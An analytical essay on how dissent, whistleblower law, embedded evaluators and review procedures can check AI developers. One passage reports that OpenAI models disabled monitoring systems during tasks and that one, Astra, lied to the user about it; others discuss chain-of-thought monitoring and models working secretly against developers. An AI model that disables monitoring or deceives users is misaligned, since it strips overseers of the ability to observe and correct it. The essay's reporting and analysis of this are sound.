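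An outsider can partly correct for this by asking whether the employees would gain from what they ask for. A slower company would probably be worth less, at least for a while, so employees who own its shares and ask it to slow down are more credible than those who ask it to speed up. Their warnings can still be wrong, and people whose careers depend on AI safety research may overrate its importance.

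It also matters who has the final say. An employee who refuses to work on a weapon decides only how to use their own labour, while staff who force a company to cancel a weapons contract also decide for other people. The July statement avoided much of this problem by asking governments to build tools for slowing AI development. Elected officials would then decide whether to use them, and in September Trump rejected a slowdown.

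## What silences internal dissent, and what protects it?

Employees who think their company is going wrong may lose money, friends or a career if they say so. Most of the detailed evidence about AI developers concerns OpenAI, because many people have left and described what happened. Other developers may treat their critics better or worse without outsiders knowing.

### Exit agreements and shares

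Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement that barred them from criticising the company for life. They were not supposed to mention the agreement either. If they refused, OpenAI could cancel equity they had already earned or exclude them from the occasional sales in which staff of an unlisted company can turn their equity into cash.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. By refusing, he risked losing nearly $2 million, about 85 per cent of his family's wealth (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). The news site Vox reported the terms that May. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he was embarrassed and had not known about them, but Vox then published company documents with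 his signature that gave OpenAI the power to take equity back. Within a week OpenAI promised not to cancel anyone's earned equity and released most former employees from the ban on criticism. In July an Anthropic co-founder acknowledged that his company had put similar bans in some severance agreements, and said it would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns.

Owning shares can discourage criticism even without such an agreement. Suppose an engineer owns $3 million of her company's shares and will receive another $1 million if she stays. She thinks a public warning would create a 5 per cent chance of dismissal and lower the share price by 2 per cent. The warning would cost her $110,000 on average, while any benefit would go mostly to other people. However, wealth from shares can also make people bolder, because an engineer who has already sold enough shares to live on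 can afford to lose her job.

Ordinary confidentiality agreements remain in force. They have a legitimate purpose, but an employee may be unable to explain why a model is dangerous without describing how it works.

### Belief in the mission, and critics who leave

Many people join a developer because they think its work is vital, which can make them slow to believe it is doing harm. There is little direct evidence of how often this keeps them quiet, since people who stay silent rarely give interviews about it. Belief in the mission can also lead to dissent. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher believes company is "fairly close" to AGI* quotes a letter in which Kokotajlo and a co-signatory said they had joined OpenAI to make its systems safe, and resigned when they no longer trusted the company to do so.

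Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* named eight people known for their safety concerns who had left OpenAI by mid-May 2024, including two whom the company had reportedly dismissed. Four of the eight appear not to have signed the November 2023 letter demanding Altman's return, though more than 90% of all employees did. This suggests that the people least loyal to Altman were the most likely to leave, but Transformer looked only at departures among safety staff, who may have been less likely than other employees to sign.

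One of the eight, Jan Leike, had co-led a team working on how to control future AI. He said the team was "struggling for compute", although OpenAI had promised it 20 per cent of its computing power. OpenAI dissolved the team after its leaders left. Kokotajlo estimated that by August only about 16 of some 30 people working on the safety of very advanced AI remained. He described those who had left as "individually giving up", and told Fortune (2024) that researchers who wanted to publish work on the risks of such AI faced a "chilling effect".

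Kokotajlo is a critic of OpenAI, and his estimate does not show whether other teams lost people as quickly. Leike and another senior researcher, John Schulman, moved to Anthropic, so the industry kept their expertise even though OpenAI lost two possible dissenters. OpenAI also hired new safety researchers and dismissed three of them in October 2026.

### Earlier dismissals at OpenAI

In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking information, as Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported. Aschenbrenner said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. He also said OpenAI had warned him after he sent the board a memo about weak security. OpenAI denied that his concerns led to his dismissal.

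In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about children. The company accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody can prove a dismissal like this was retaliation. An employer that acted fairly has equal difficulty convincing outsiders, because much of the evidence is confidential.

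### Korbak, Balesni and Wang

Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang worked on safety at OpenAI. Korbak and Balesni specialised in keeping a model's reasoning visible. Reasoning models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people can read this "chain of thought" for signs of cheating or harmful plans. Some new designs might let models do more of their reasoning where nobody can read it.

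Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a syndicated *Wall Street Journal* report, describes the events that led to their dismissal:

1. In August, Balesni and some colleagues proposed that developers agree not to adopt designs that hide a model's reasoning. He says he had permission to discuss the proposal with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a safety organisation, and sent him a version without company secrets.
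2. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. METR had hired Greenblatt to help, and Korbak wrote to him through OpenAI's own messaging system and on Signal, an encrypted app.
3. On 1 September *The Information* reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a technique that revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began to look for the source.
4. Later that month, security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. They found that some of the Signal chats with Greenblatt were set to delete messages automatically.
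5. About a week later, OpenAI called the three to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and dismissed them. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* gives the date as 1 October.

OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired broke clear rules on sensitive information. Its research leaders said in a 9 October statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, that the investigation had found a breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers had described. They said the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, and that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for doing so. The company has not published its findings. It told the *Journal* that it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the firings.

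The researchers say OpenAI gave them no written explanation. They describe what it told them as follows:

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | Researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR | "Talking to METR was my job" |
| Balesni | Talking too much to outside safety organisations | He had permission and shared no secrets |
| Wang | Reading an executive's email | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked; she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it within minutes |

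Korbak, Wang and Balesni all deny leaking to *The Information*, and so does Greenblatt. Korbak believes he was really fired for his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its models, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). The three researchers' open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, says that OpenAI was still writing its rules for the Hugging Face investigation while it was under way.

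Both sides could be partly right. OpenAI may not have wanted to punish criticism but still enforced a rule that safety researchers are especially likely to break, because their work involves talking to outsiders. It would help to know whether OpenAI also dismissed recruiters or salespeople who used disappearing messages with outsiders. A company can defensibly dismiss someone who leaks its model designs, but outsiders can't tell whether anyone in this case did.

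On 29 October, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar asked OpenAI to say by 13 November what the three had shared, with whom, and whether it had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns. OpenAI does not appear to have published a reply. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*, reports that the House Democrats also claimed in their letter that two employees had warned executives, months before the attack on Hugging Face, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time. If this is accurate, the employees' early warning made no difference.

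The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR, but on 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other evaluators, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* says the evaluators can get model files, source code and conversations with OpenAI's researchers where an evaluation needs them.

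But the evaluators get much less than the employee-like access Altman promised in September. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that they have short contracts, cannot read OpenAI's internal messaging system and can talk only to certain people. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. All three dismissed researchers called the arrangement a retreat from Altman's promise.

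Korbak says the three have heard from former colleagues who are now afraid to raise concerns or talk to outsiders. He has an interest in saying so, and nobody has published a survey of OpenAI's staff. In late November, more than two dozen people were still willing to tell a journalist about safety disputes at OpenAI and Anthropic. Most people who fear dismissal will talk only anonymously, if at all. Managers may then learn about a disagreement from a newspaper instead of hearing the argument directly.

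### Why the law fits gradual change badly

Most American whistleblower laws protect private-sector employees who report that their employer has broken the law. In the invented company whose nonprofit board gradually lost control, employees would have had no violation to report, because all four decisions were lawful. An employee who told a journalist that the decisions were dangerous together would have had little protection.

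Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind made a similar complaint in June 2024, in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns", and that ordinary protections did not help because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked developers to:

- stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and stop punishing such criticism financially;
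- let staff report concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation;
- support a culture of open criticism;
- not retaliate against people who disclose confidential information publicly after other channels have failed.

A law can protect warnings about danger as well as reports of crimes. Federal employees in the United States have this protection if the danger is "substantial and specific", and New York gives private-sector workers something similar. But courts ask how likely the harm is, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be. An employee could probably meet this standard by reporting that a model was about to help someone make a virus. An employee who reported that the board could no longer dismiss the chief executive would find it much harder to meet, because the board's loss of power makes a future disaster harder to prevent without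 making any particular disaster likely.

Newer laws and bills cover more, as the table shows. The column on the federal bill draws partly on Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

| | California's SB 53 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act | EU whistleblower directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Still a bill in November 2026 | Covers breaches of the EU's AI Act since August 2026 |
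| Who has protection | Employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees, and independent contractors | Current and former workers, contractors, job applicants and shareholders |
| What they can report | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | Security weaknesses, breaches of federal law, or failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Breaches of EU law, including acts that defeat its purpose |
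| Whom they can tell | The state's attorney general, federal authorities, their managers, or colleagues who can investigate | Federal officials, Congress or their employer | Their employer or a public authority; the public in limited circumstances |

SB 53 also requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal channel and report on it to their directors every quarter. The law's main weakness is its high threshold for a catastrophic risk, which is 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, the same as in Anthropic's draft bill. Sayidali and colleagues consider the standard in the AI Whistleblower Protection Act better suited to uncertain risks. The employees' warning to OpenAI's executives about poor monitoring might not have met SB 53's threshold, since the attack that followed fell far short of it.

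SB 53 partly covers broken promises. It requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks, so an employee can report a company for secretly ignoring its framework. But a company can lawfully weaken the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. An employee who objects only to the change then has nothing illegal to report.

Korbak, Balesni and Wang probably held jobs that SB 53 covers, but the law does not list private evaluators such as METR among the people an employee can safely tell. It might have protected their warnings to managers if they reasonably believed the danger was catastrophic. To win a case, they would have to show that those warnings contributed to their dismissal. OpenAI would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

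The federal bill would give dismissed employees up to six years to bring a claim and stop companies from forcing them into private arbitration. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025. In June 2026, he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In September, Grassley tried to pass the original bill without a full vote, but failed.

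The EU's whistleblower directive may be the law best suited to gradual change, because it covers acts that technically comply with a rule but defeat its purpose. It also protects workers who go public if they reasonably believe there is an imminent danger to the public, or if the authorities fail to act within a set period, usually three months. But most of the leading developers' researchers work in the United States or Britain, so the directive will protect few of them.

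### How whistleblowers fare

Whistleblowers uncover a significant share of ordinary corporate wrongdoing. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees brought 17 per cent of them to light, compared with 10 per cent for auditors and 7 per cent for the Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial regulator. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' 2024 report covered 1,921 cases from many countries. Tips uncovered 43 per cent of them, and more than half of the tips came from employees. Both studies cover only discovered frauds, so they cannot show how often employees knew and said nothing.

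Many whistleblowers suffer serious retaliation. In 82 per cent of the cases where Dyck and colleagues could name the employee, the employee reported being dismissed, leaving under pressure or having their duties significantly changed. Retaliation seems less common in everyday cases. In a 2010 survey of American federal employees, about a third of those identified as the source of a report said they had experienced reprisals or threats.

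Money seems to encourage reporting. In health care, people who expose fraud against the government can receive a share of the money it recovers. Employees revealed 41 per cent of the health care frauds in the 2010 study, compared with 14 per cent of those in other industries. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act offers no such rewards. They would be hard to design for gradual change, because the government recovers no money when someone reveals that a board has become weaker.

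### What happens when AI does the work?

Laws can protect employees who speak up, but only if the company still needs employees. In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude had "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic had earlier said that Claude wrote over 80 per cent of its code, but writing code is a narrower task.

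Anthropic used its own models to produce the 26 per cent figure, and people still supervised the work. The figure also measures work, not how many people's cooperation the company needs. Anthropic had roughly 5,600 employees in summer 2026, judging by the LinkedIn estimates behind Mowshowitz's count of signatories. If these employees used Claude to do more research, the company might still depend on them as much as before.

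Automation would matter more if it let a company carry out a secret plan with fewer people. Suppose each person who knows about a dangerous plan has a 2 per cent chance of reporting it. If the plan needs 100 people, the chance that at least one of them will report it is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87 per cent.

If AI reduces the number of employees involved to 10, the chance that at least one blows the whistle falls to about 18 per cent. This assumes that people decide independently. In practice, one person's warning may encourage others, and a manager may choose the ten most loyal employees. Automation weakens refusals to work even more than it weakens whistleblowing, because a strike needs enough people to stop the work, while one person can warn the public.

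### Can a model refuse?

Anthropic has proposed that its models replace some of this lost resistance. In January 2026 it published a new constitution for Claude, which describes how the company wants Claude to behave and which it uses in training. Anthropic asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate seizures of power have usually needed, and to refuse to help with them, even if the request comes from Anthropic. It asks Claude to judge whether a use of power is legitimate by considering whether the process is fair, whether courts or elections can still hold the people involved to account, and whether they are acting openly.

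Such refusals could be a real obstacle to the AI-enabled coups that Davidson and colleagues describe, particularly if the plotters had already replaced most of their staff with AI. Outsiders could also test a model's refusals in advance, which is hard to do with people.

The main objection to relying on a model to refuse is that the company trains it. If Claude resisted a plan, Anthropic's leaders could train a version that complied. The constitution covers Anthropic's general-purpose models, and the company says that some specialised models do not fully fit it. Retraining would still require help from a few employees, who would become more important as a check, but the retrained model could then do the work of thousands of people.

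Copies of a model such as Claude have the same training and will often respond in the same way, so they don't resist independently as people with different consciences can. If one copy is willing to help with a plan, most of the others probably will be too.

Training is not fully reliable either. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* mentions two cases in which OpenAI's models disabled monitoring systems while doing a task. In one, Astra reportedly lied to the user about it. The cases show that developers can't yet count on a model to respect limits, although these models were not refusing orders.

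Anthropic gives Claude less freedom to dissent than a human employee has. Claude can openly decline a task, but for now Anthropic wants it to more or less rule out reporting misconduct to outsiders without permission, because the company thinks Claude's judgement is not good enough and that mistakes could do serious harm. This precaution is reasonable, since someone could fool a model with forged documents. But it means that if Claude replaces an employee, it can refuse a task as the employee could, though it can't warn the public.

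Even a reliable model would find it hard to resist gradual change. Claude might refuse to help rig a board election, but it would have little reason not to draft a shorter testing schedule, a stricter confidentiality rule or a new class of shares, because each could have a good explanation. It might also see each request separately, without knowing what the company had asked other copies to do the year before.

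## Which safeguards judge a series of decisions as a whole?

A director, a judge or a copy of Claude that considers one decision at a time can approve every step in a harmful series. Lawmakers have faced this problem in other fields, and some have told officials to look at the whole series.

### Mergers, forests and surveillance

American law forbids mergers that may substantially lessen competition. A company can try to get around this by buying many small rivals, none of which matters much alone. Under Guideline 8 of the 2023 Merger Guidelines, when a merger is part of a series, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission may examine the whole series. They consider the company's earlier deals, including any that fell through, and its reasons for wanting more acquisitions.

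The FTC made this kind of argument in September 2023, shortly before the guidelines came out, when it sued U.S. Anesthesia Partners. It alleged that the company had bought over a dozen anaesthetists' practices in Texas since 2012 and then raised prices. In 2024 a judge let the case against the company proceed but dismissed the claims against Welsh Carson, the investment firm that created it. Welsh Carson later settled and agreed to give the FTC advance notice of some future deals.

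The FTC sued eleven years after the first purchase, so a power to review past decisions may be used too late unless someone tracks them from the start. The guidelines also don't bind courts. They stayed in effect after the change of administration in 2025, but officials can replace them without Congress's approval.

Environmental law had a stronger rule. The National Environmental Policy Act of 1970 requires federal agencies to study the effects of major projects before approving them. From 1978, government-wide regulations required agencies to add a project's effects to those of other past, present and foreseeable projects, because minor actions could be significant together. In 2004, a federal appeals court found that an agency had approved timber sales in one Oregon watershed without properly assessing their combined effects.

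Even then, an agency could do the study and still approve a harmful project. The White House withdrew the regulations in 2025, and that May the Supreme Court ruled that an agency reviewing a new railway in Utah did not have to study the oil drilling and refining it would encourage, because those were separate projects. Agencies must still consider a project's reasonably foreseeable effects, but no government-wide regulation now requires them to add up the effects of separate projects.

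A sunset clause makes a law expire on a fixed date unless legislators renew it. Congress attached one to 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent, which suggests that legislators often renew powers they are used to. One of the other two allowed the government to demand business records, and intelligence agencies used it to collect Americans' telephone records in bulk. Edward Snowden revealed this in 2013. Congress had to vote when the power was next due to expire, in 2015, and renewed it without bulk collection. The power lapsed in 2020. Sunset clauses therefore seem to work best when legislators have learned something new.

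Expiry dates can also remove protections. The US federal ban on assault weapons expired in 2004 because Congress did not renew it. A developer that wanted to preserve its safeguards would put expiry dates only on exceptions to its safety rules.

### Comparing today's checks with the original ones

The simplest proposal for AI developers is a regular review, perhaps every two years, that lists every check on the company and compares the list with the checks in place on a fixed starting date. Reviewers would ask who could have stopped a dangerous training run on that date and who could stop one now.

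Comparing a rule with its previous version can miss a great deal. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define the fourth level of its safety standards by the time it reached the third. It released Claude Opus 4, its first model at the third level, in May 2025, and Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the promise had disappeared. Anthropic's main version history did not explicitly mention the removal, but a marked-up document linked from the same page discussed it. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that it had since defined fourth-level thresholds. It had not published the detailed warning tests it had also promised.

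A fixed baseline is most useful against changes too small to notice. It also helps when people's standards have shifted, if reviewers judge by the reasons the company gave when it created each check. It does nothing about competition from careless rivals.

The review can also reveal a problem late. In the earlier example of a company with six checks, the third removal was the first mistake, but it still left the company about 4 points better off than at the start. The total became negative only after the fourth removal. So reviewers should also ask whether the company would benefit from restoring the check it removed most recently.

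OpenAI already has to tell two attorneys general about significant changes to its governance, and they could ask for such a comparison. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could commission one, and California could require one from every large developer that revises its safety framework.

A company could weaken the review by choosing a later baseline. If OpenAI measured changes from its October 2025 restructuring, the removal of limits on investors' profits would not count as a loss. A company could also count checks without weighing their importance, so that three new reporting duties seemed to make up for a lost veto.

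### Consent from outside

A review only describes what has already happened. A stronger safeguard would require a developer to get an outsider's consent before weakening one of its own limits.

American voting law worked this way for almost fifty years. Under the Voting Rights Act of 1965, places with a history of discrimination needed federal approval before they changed any voting rule. They had to show that the change would not leave minority voters worse off, and the Justice Department had 60 days to object. In 2013, the Supreme Court ended the system in practice by striking down the formula that decided which places it covered. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote in her dissent that the department had blocked more than 700 changes between 1982 and 2006.

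Requiring an outsider's consent helps when standards slip gradually, because the outsider has not spent a year getting used to less oversight. It also helps when a decision harms people who have no say in it, if the outsider represents them. But it could make the problem of competition worse, because a developer that needs permission to loosen a rule might fall behind a rival that doesn't. To reduce that risk, the developer could be allowed to loosen a rule immediately in an emergency, with the change expiring after 90 days unless the outsider agrees to it.

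For OpenAI, the attorneys general are the natural outsiders, and they could enforce a consent rule in court. Other developers would have to sign a contract with an independent body or wait for a law. Anthropic's trust is only partly outside the company, and the board currently has to consult it about some changes but doesn't need its agreement.

Somebody would have to decide what counts as weakening. Four of the six substantive revisions to Anthropic's safety policy between October 2024 and July 2026 loosened one term while tightening another. A company could loosen an important term alongside several popular improvements, or call the change a clarification. It could also avoid the rule by making fewer promises. Anthropic might never have published its original pledge to pause if it had needed someone's permission to withdraw it.

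### A public register of decisions

Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, propose that developers put a named person on every consequential decision. Before acting, the company would start a record of:

- the source of the evidence;
- the people who objected in advance, and their arguments;
- the person who made the decision;
- whether anyone could still stop or undo it;
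- how things turned out.

For each decision in the register, the public would see a summary that named the decision's owner and stated whether anyone had challenged it and what happened. An independent supervisor would read the full record, including the challengers' names, which would stay confidential so that junior staff could object safely. Anyone who overrode a warning would be named. The register would have to include earlier decisions that make a release almost inevitable, such as which tests to run and which incidents to class as minor.

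Developers would also publish a map of who can stop three kinds of action: starting a very large training run, releasing a very capable model, and letting autonomous agents work outside a closed test environment. The map would show who could override each person and which body would have to be told about an override. Rosenbacke and colleagues want developers to show that somebody has used or tested each power to stop, or admit that nobody has. They think the most revealing number is how many decisions changed after a challenge.

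Two published "clocks" would show how long each new system took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. They are meant to show whether a company is training its next model before it has dealt with serious questions about the last one. They don't measure safety, because the length of a check doesn't show how good it was.

A developer could publish all this next week without anyone else's agreement, and publishing it is the only step Rosenbacke and colleagues ask for now. Doing so would reveal how the company is governed without revealing how its models work, and would not require the company to slow down.

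The register preserves the original reasons for each decision, so later directors can tell whether their standards have changed. It also makes the people a decision harms harder to ignore, if a challenger has spoken up for them. But it records decisions one by one, so a reader could find every entry reasonable and miss their combined effect. The map is a better safeguard against gradual change. If a developer published it every year, anyone could compare the newest version with the first and see who had lost the power to refuse.

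At first nobody could enforce the register, although customers and investors could refuse to deal with a company that did not keep one. Rosenbacke and colleagues expect much of what companies publish to be fluent and impossible to check. A company could also add the objections after deciding, which would make it look as if dissent could have changed the outcome. Three of the four researchers disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review. The four draw on fifty older practices, from football refereeing to flight recorders, as illustrations rather than proof that the proposal would work.

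### Evaluators inside the company

Developers have gone furthest with embedded evaluators, the outsiders to whom Amodei and Altman promised employee-like access in September 2026.

Anthropic started with METR, giving six of its employees office space, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic cannot veto their findings about its risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly dispute. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers published, so the negotiations seem to have improved the terms.

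OpenAI announced four evaluators on 16 November. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticises the company for deciding, in many cases, who may join the evaluators' teams and whom they may interview. OpenAI told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that no standards for such work exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

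| Company | Evaluator | Work | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Broad assessment of risks and practices | No access to model architecture, customer data or legally privileged files |
| Anthropic | SecureBio | Reviews the chemical and biological part of one risk report | Needs approval to publish |
| Anthropic | Accenture | Model tests and attempts to defeat safeguards | Anthropic pays it |
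| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Four months on whether models could secretly work against their developer | Staff must be pre-approved |
| OpenAI | METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR proposed |
| OpenAI | Transluce | Six weeks on the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Cannot publish results on internal-only models |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | Studies models' inner workings during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's researchers |

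Evaluators can help outsiders who are harmed by a company's decisions, by telling them about dangers the company might prefer to keep quiet. They can also notice a slow decline if they stay long enough. METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports repeatedly since October 2025, so it can compare them, while a team that leaves after six weeks will mostly see conditions at that time. Mowshowitz also points out that none of OpenAI's four evaluators is assigned to check whether the company keeps its own safety commitments, which is where gradual weakening would be easiest to find.

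Evaluators sometimes publicly disagree with the developers they evaluate. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the automated research section of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR could publish that finding but could not make Anthropic stop anything. Developers make their promises voluntarily, and at most a contract binds them.

Money and scope are most likely to weaken the arrangement. Anthropic says evaluators should not own equity in the company they evaluate. But Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, and that a group of evaluators has argued against such commercial ties. OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to a report Mowshowitz cites. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, but developers give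 it access and free use of their models, and its work would be much harder if they stopped.

The teams are also small. METR and Redwood Research sent three people to investigate the Hugging Face attack, and they had six days on site. They had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Europe's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access for evaluators, but Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out that it does not define the word, so a regulator would struggle to show that a company had provided too little.

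### Bodies that can order a company to stop

Anthropic has compared its embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, who also work inside the companies they oversee. Rosenbacke and colleagues reply that the comparison leaves out most of what makes supervision work. A bank cannot stop paying a supervisor it dislikes, and the supervisor can escalate from questions to warnings to orders. They want an AI supervisor who is paid from a fund that all participating developers contribute to, who could halt the three kinds of action on the map, and whom the developer could not dismiss.

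This could begin as a contract that took effect only once enough developers had signed. Unlike the previous proposals, it would address competition, because no signatory would have to stop while its main rivals carried on. However, a developer could withdraw when the contract mattered most, or move its work to a country the contract did not cover. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore think lasting supervision needs a law, with licences and penalties.

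Regulators can also leave their legal powers unused. Switzerland's financial regulator worried about Credit Suisse for years and took many smaller measures, but never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023. American aviation officials let Boeing check much of its own work on the 737 MAX, and two of the planes later crashed, killing 346 people. An AI regulator could defer to developers in the same way if it depended on them for information and hired most of its experts from them.

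State attorneys general already have some of these powers. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", ITPro reports. Bonta had agreed a year earlier not to object to OpenAI's restructuring. If his allegations are right, approval of a company's structure is weak evidence of how it will behave, and an overseer has to be able to review the company again later.

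A regulator with strong powers could still judge each decision separately. To deal with gradual change, it would need an explicit duty to consider the decisions as a series, as in the merger guidelines, and a record of what the company looked like at the start.

### Would OpenAI's restructuring have triggered them?

Suppose all five safeguards had existed when OpenAI was founded in 2015.

| Safeguard | First step to trigger it | Probable effect |
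|---|---|---|
| Fixed-baseline review | The first review after the capped-profit company of March 2019 | Finds the board's control intact on paper; a serious warning after November 2023 |
| Outside consent | March 2019, if the rule covered selling stakes to investors; otherwise the plan of December 2024 | Consent in 2019, refusal or conditions in 2024 |
| Decision register | March 2019, then each agreement with Microsoft | Shows that the board could have refused, and how hard each deal would be to undo |
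| Embedded evaluators | None | They study models and safety practices, not ownership |
| Body with legal powers | December 2024 | Much what the attorneys general achieved in 2025 |

OpenAI's growing dependence on Microsoft between 2019 and 2023 is the hardest step to catch. A consent rule would not have applied, because Microsoft got no vote and OpenAI did not rewrite any of its promises. The register would have recorded the agreements, but a reader in 2019 could hardly have foreseen that Microsoft would one day offer jobs to the whole staff. A baseline review might have noticed the danger by 2022 if the reviewers had asked what would happen if the board dismissed Altman, but reviewers who read only the company's legal documents would have reported no change.

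### What would these safeguards cost?

Rules that are hard to weaken are also hard to fix. If Anthropic had needed an outside body's consent to change its ambiguous early thresholds, it might have had to keep them for months while that body studied the problem. OpenAI could not have raised the money it wanted under its original structure, and someone who thinks the world is better off with OpenAI at the frontier will see that as a serious drawback.

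Reviews also take time. Environmental impact statements completed between 2010 and 2018 took four and a half years on average, by the White House's count, and Congress set a two-year limit in 2023. Even in two years, a developer could release and replace several models. Reviews would burden small developers most, because they can't spread the cost of compliance over billions in revenue. Naming individuals could make them too cautious, much as surgeons judged by their death rates may refuse the sickest patients. Any official who can withhold consent can also demand favours in return for it, and the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic gives developers good reason to worry about that.

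Whether the benefits of a review outweigh these drawbacks depends mostly on how harmful the worst changes are. Suppose a developer proposes 20 changes to its rules. Seventeen are good and add 2 points each, while three are bad and subtract 15 each, so without a review the company and the public lose 11 points overall. If a review stops two of the bad changes, wrongly blocks two good ones, and causes delays that subtract half a point per proposal, they gain 5 points overall instead. But if each bad change subtracted only 5 points, the review would reduce the total gain from 19 to 15.

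This is a reason to save the slow procedures for changes that weaken a check and would be hard to reverse, such as selling voting shares or giving up a veto. A developer that wants to rewrite an ambiguous test could record the change in a public register and go ahead. The developer should not decide which category a change belongs in, since it could then avoid the slow procedures by calling every change minor.
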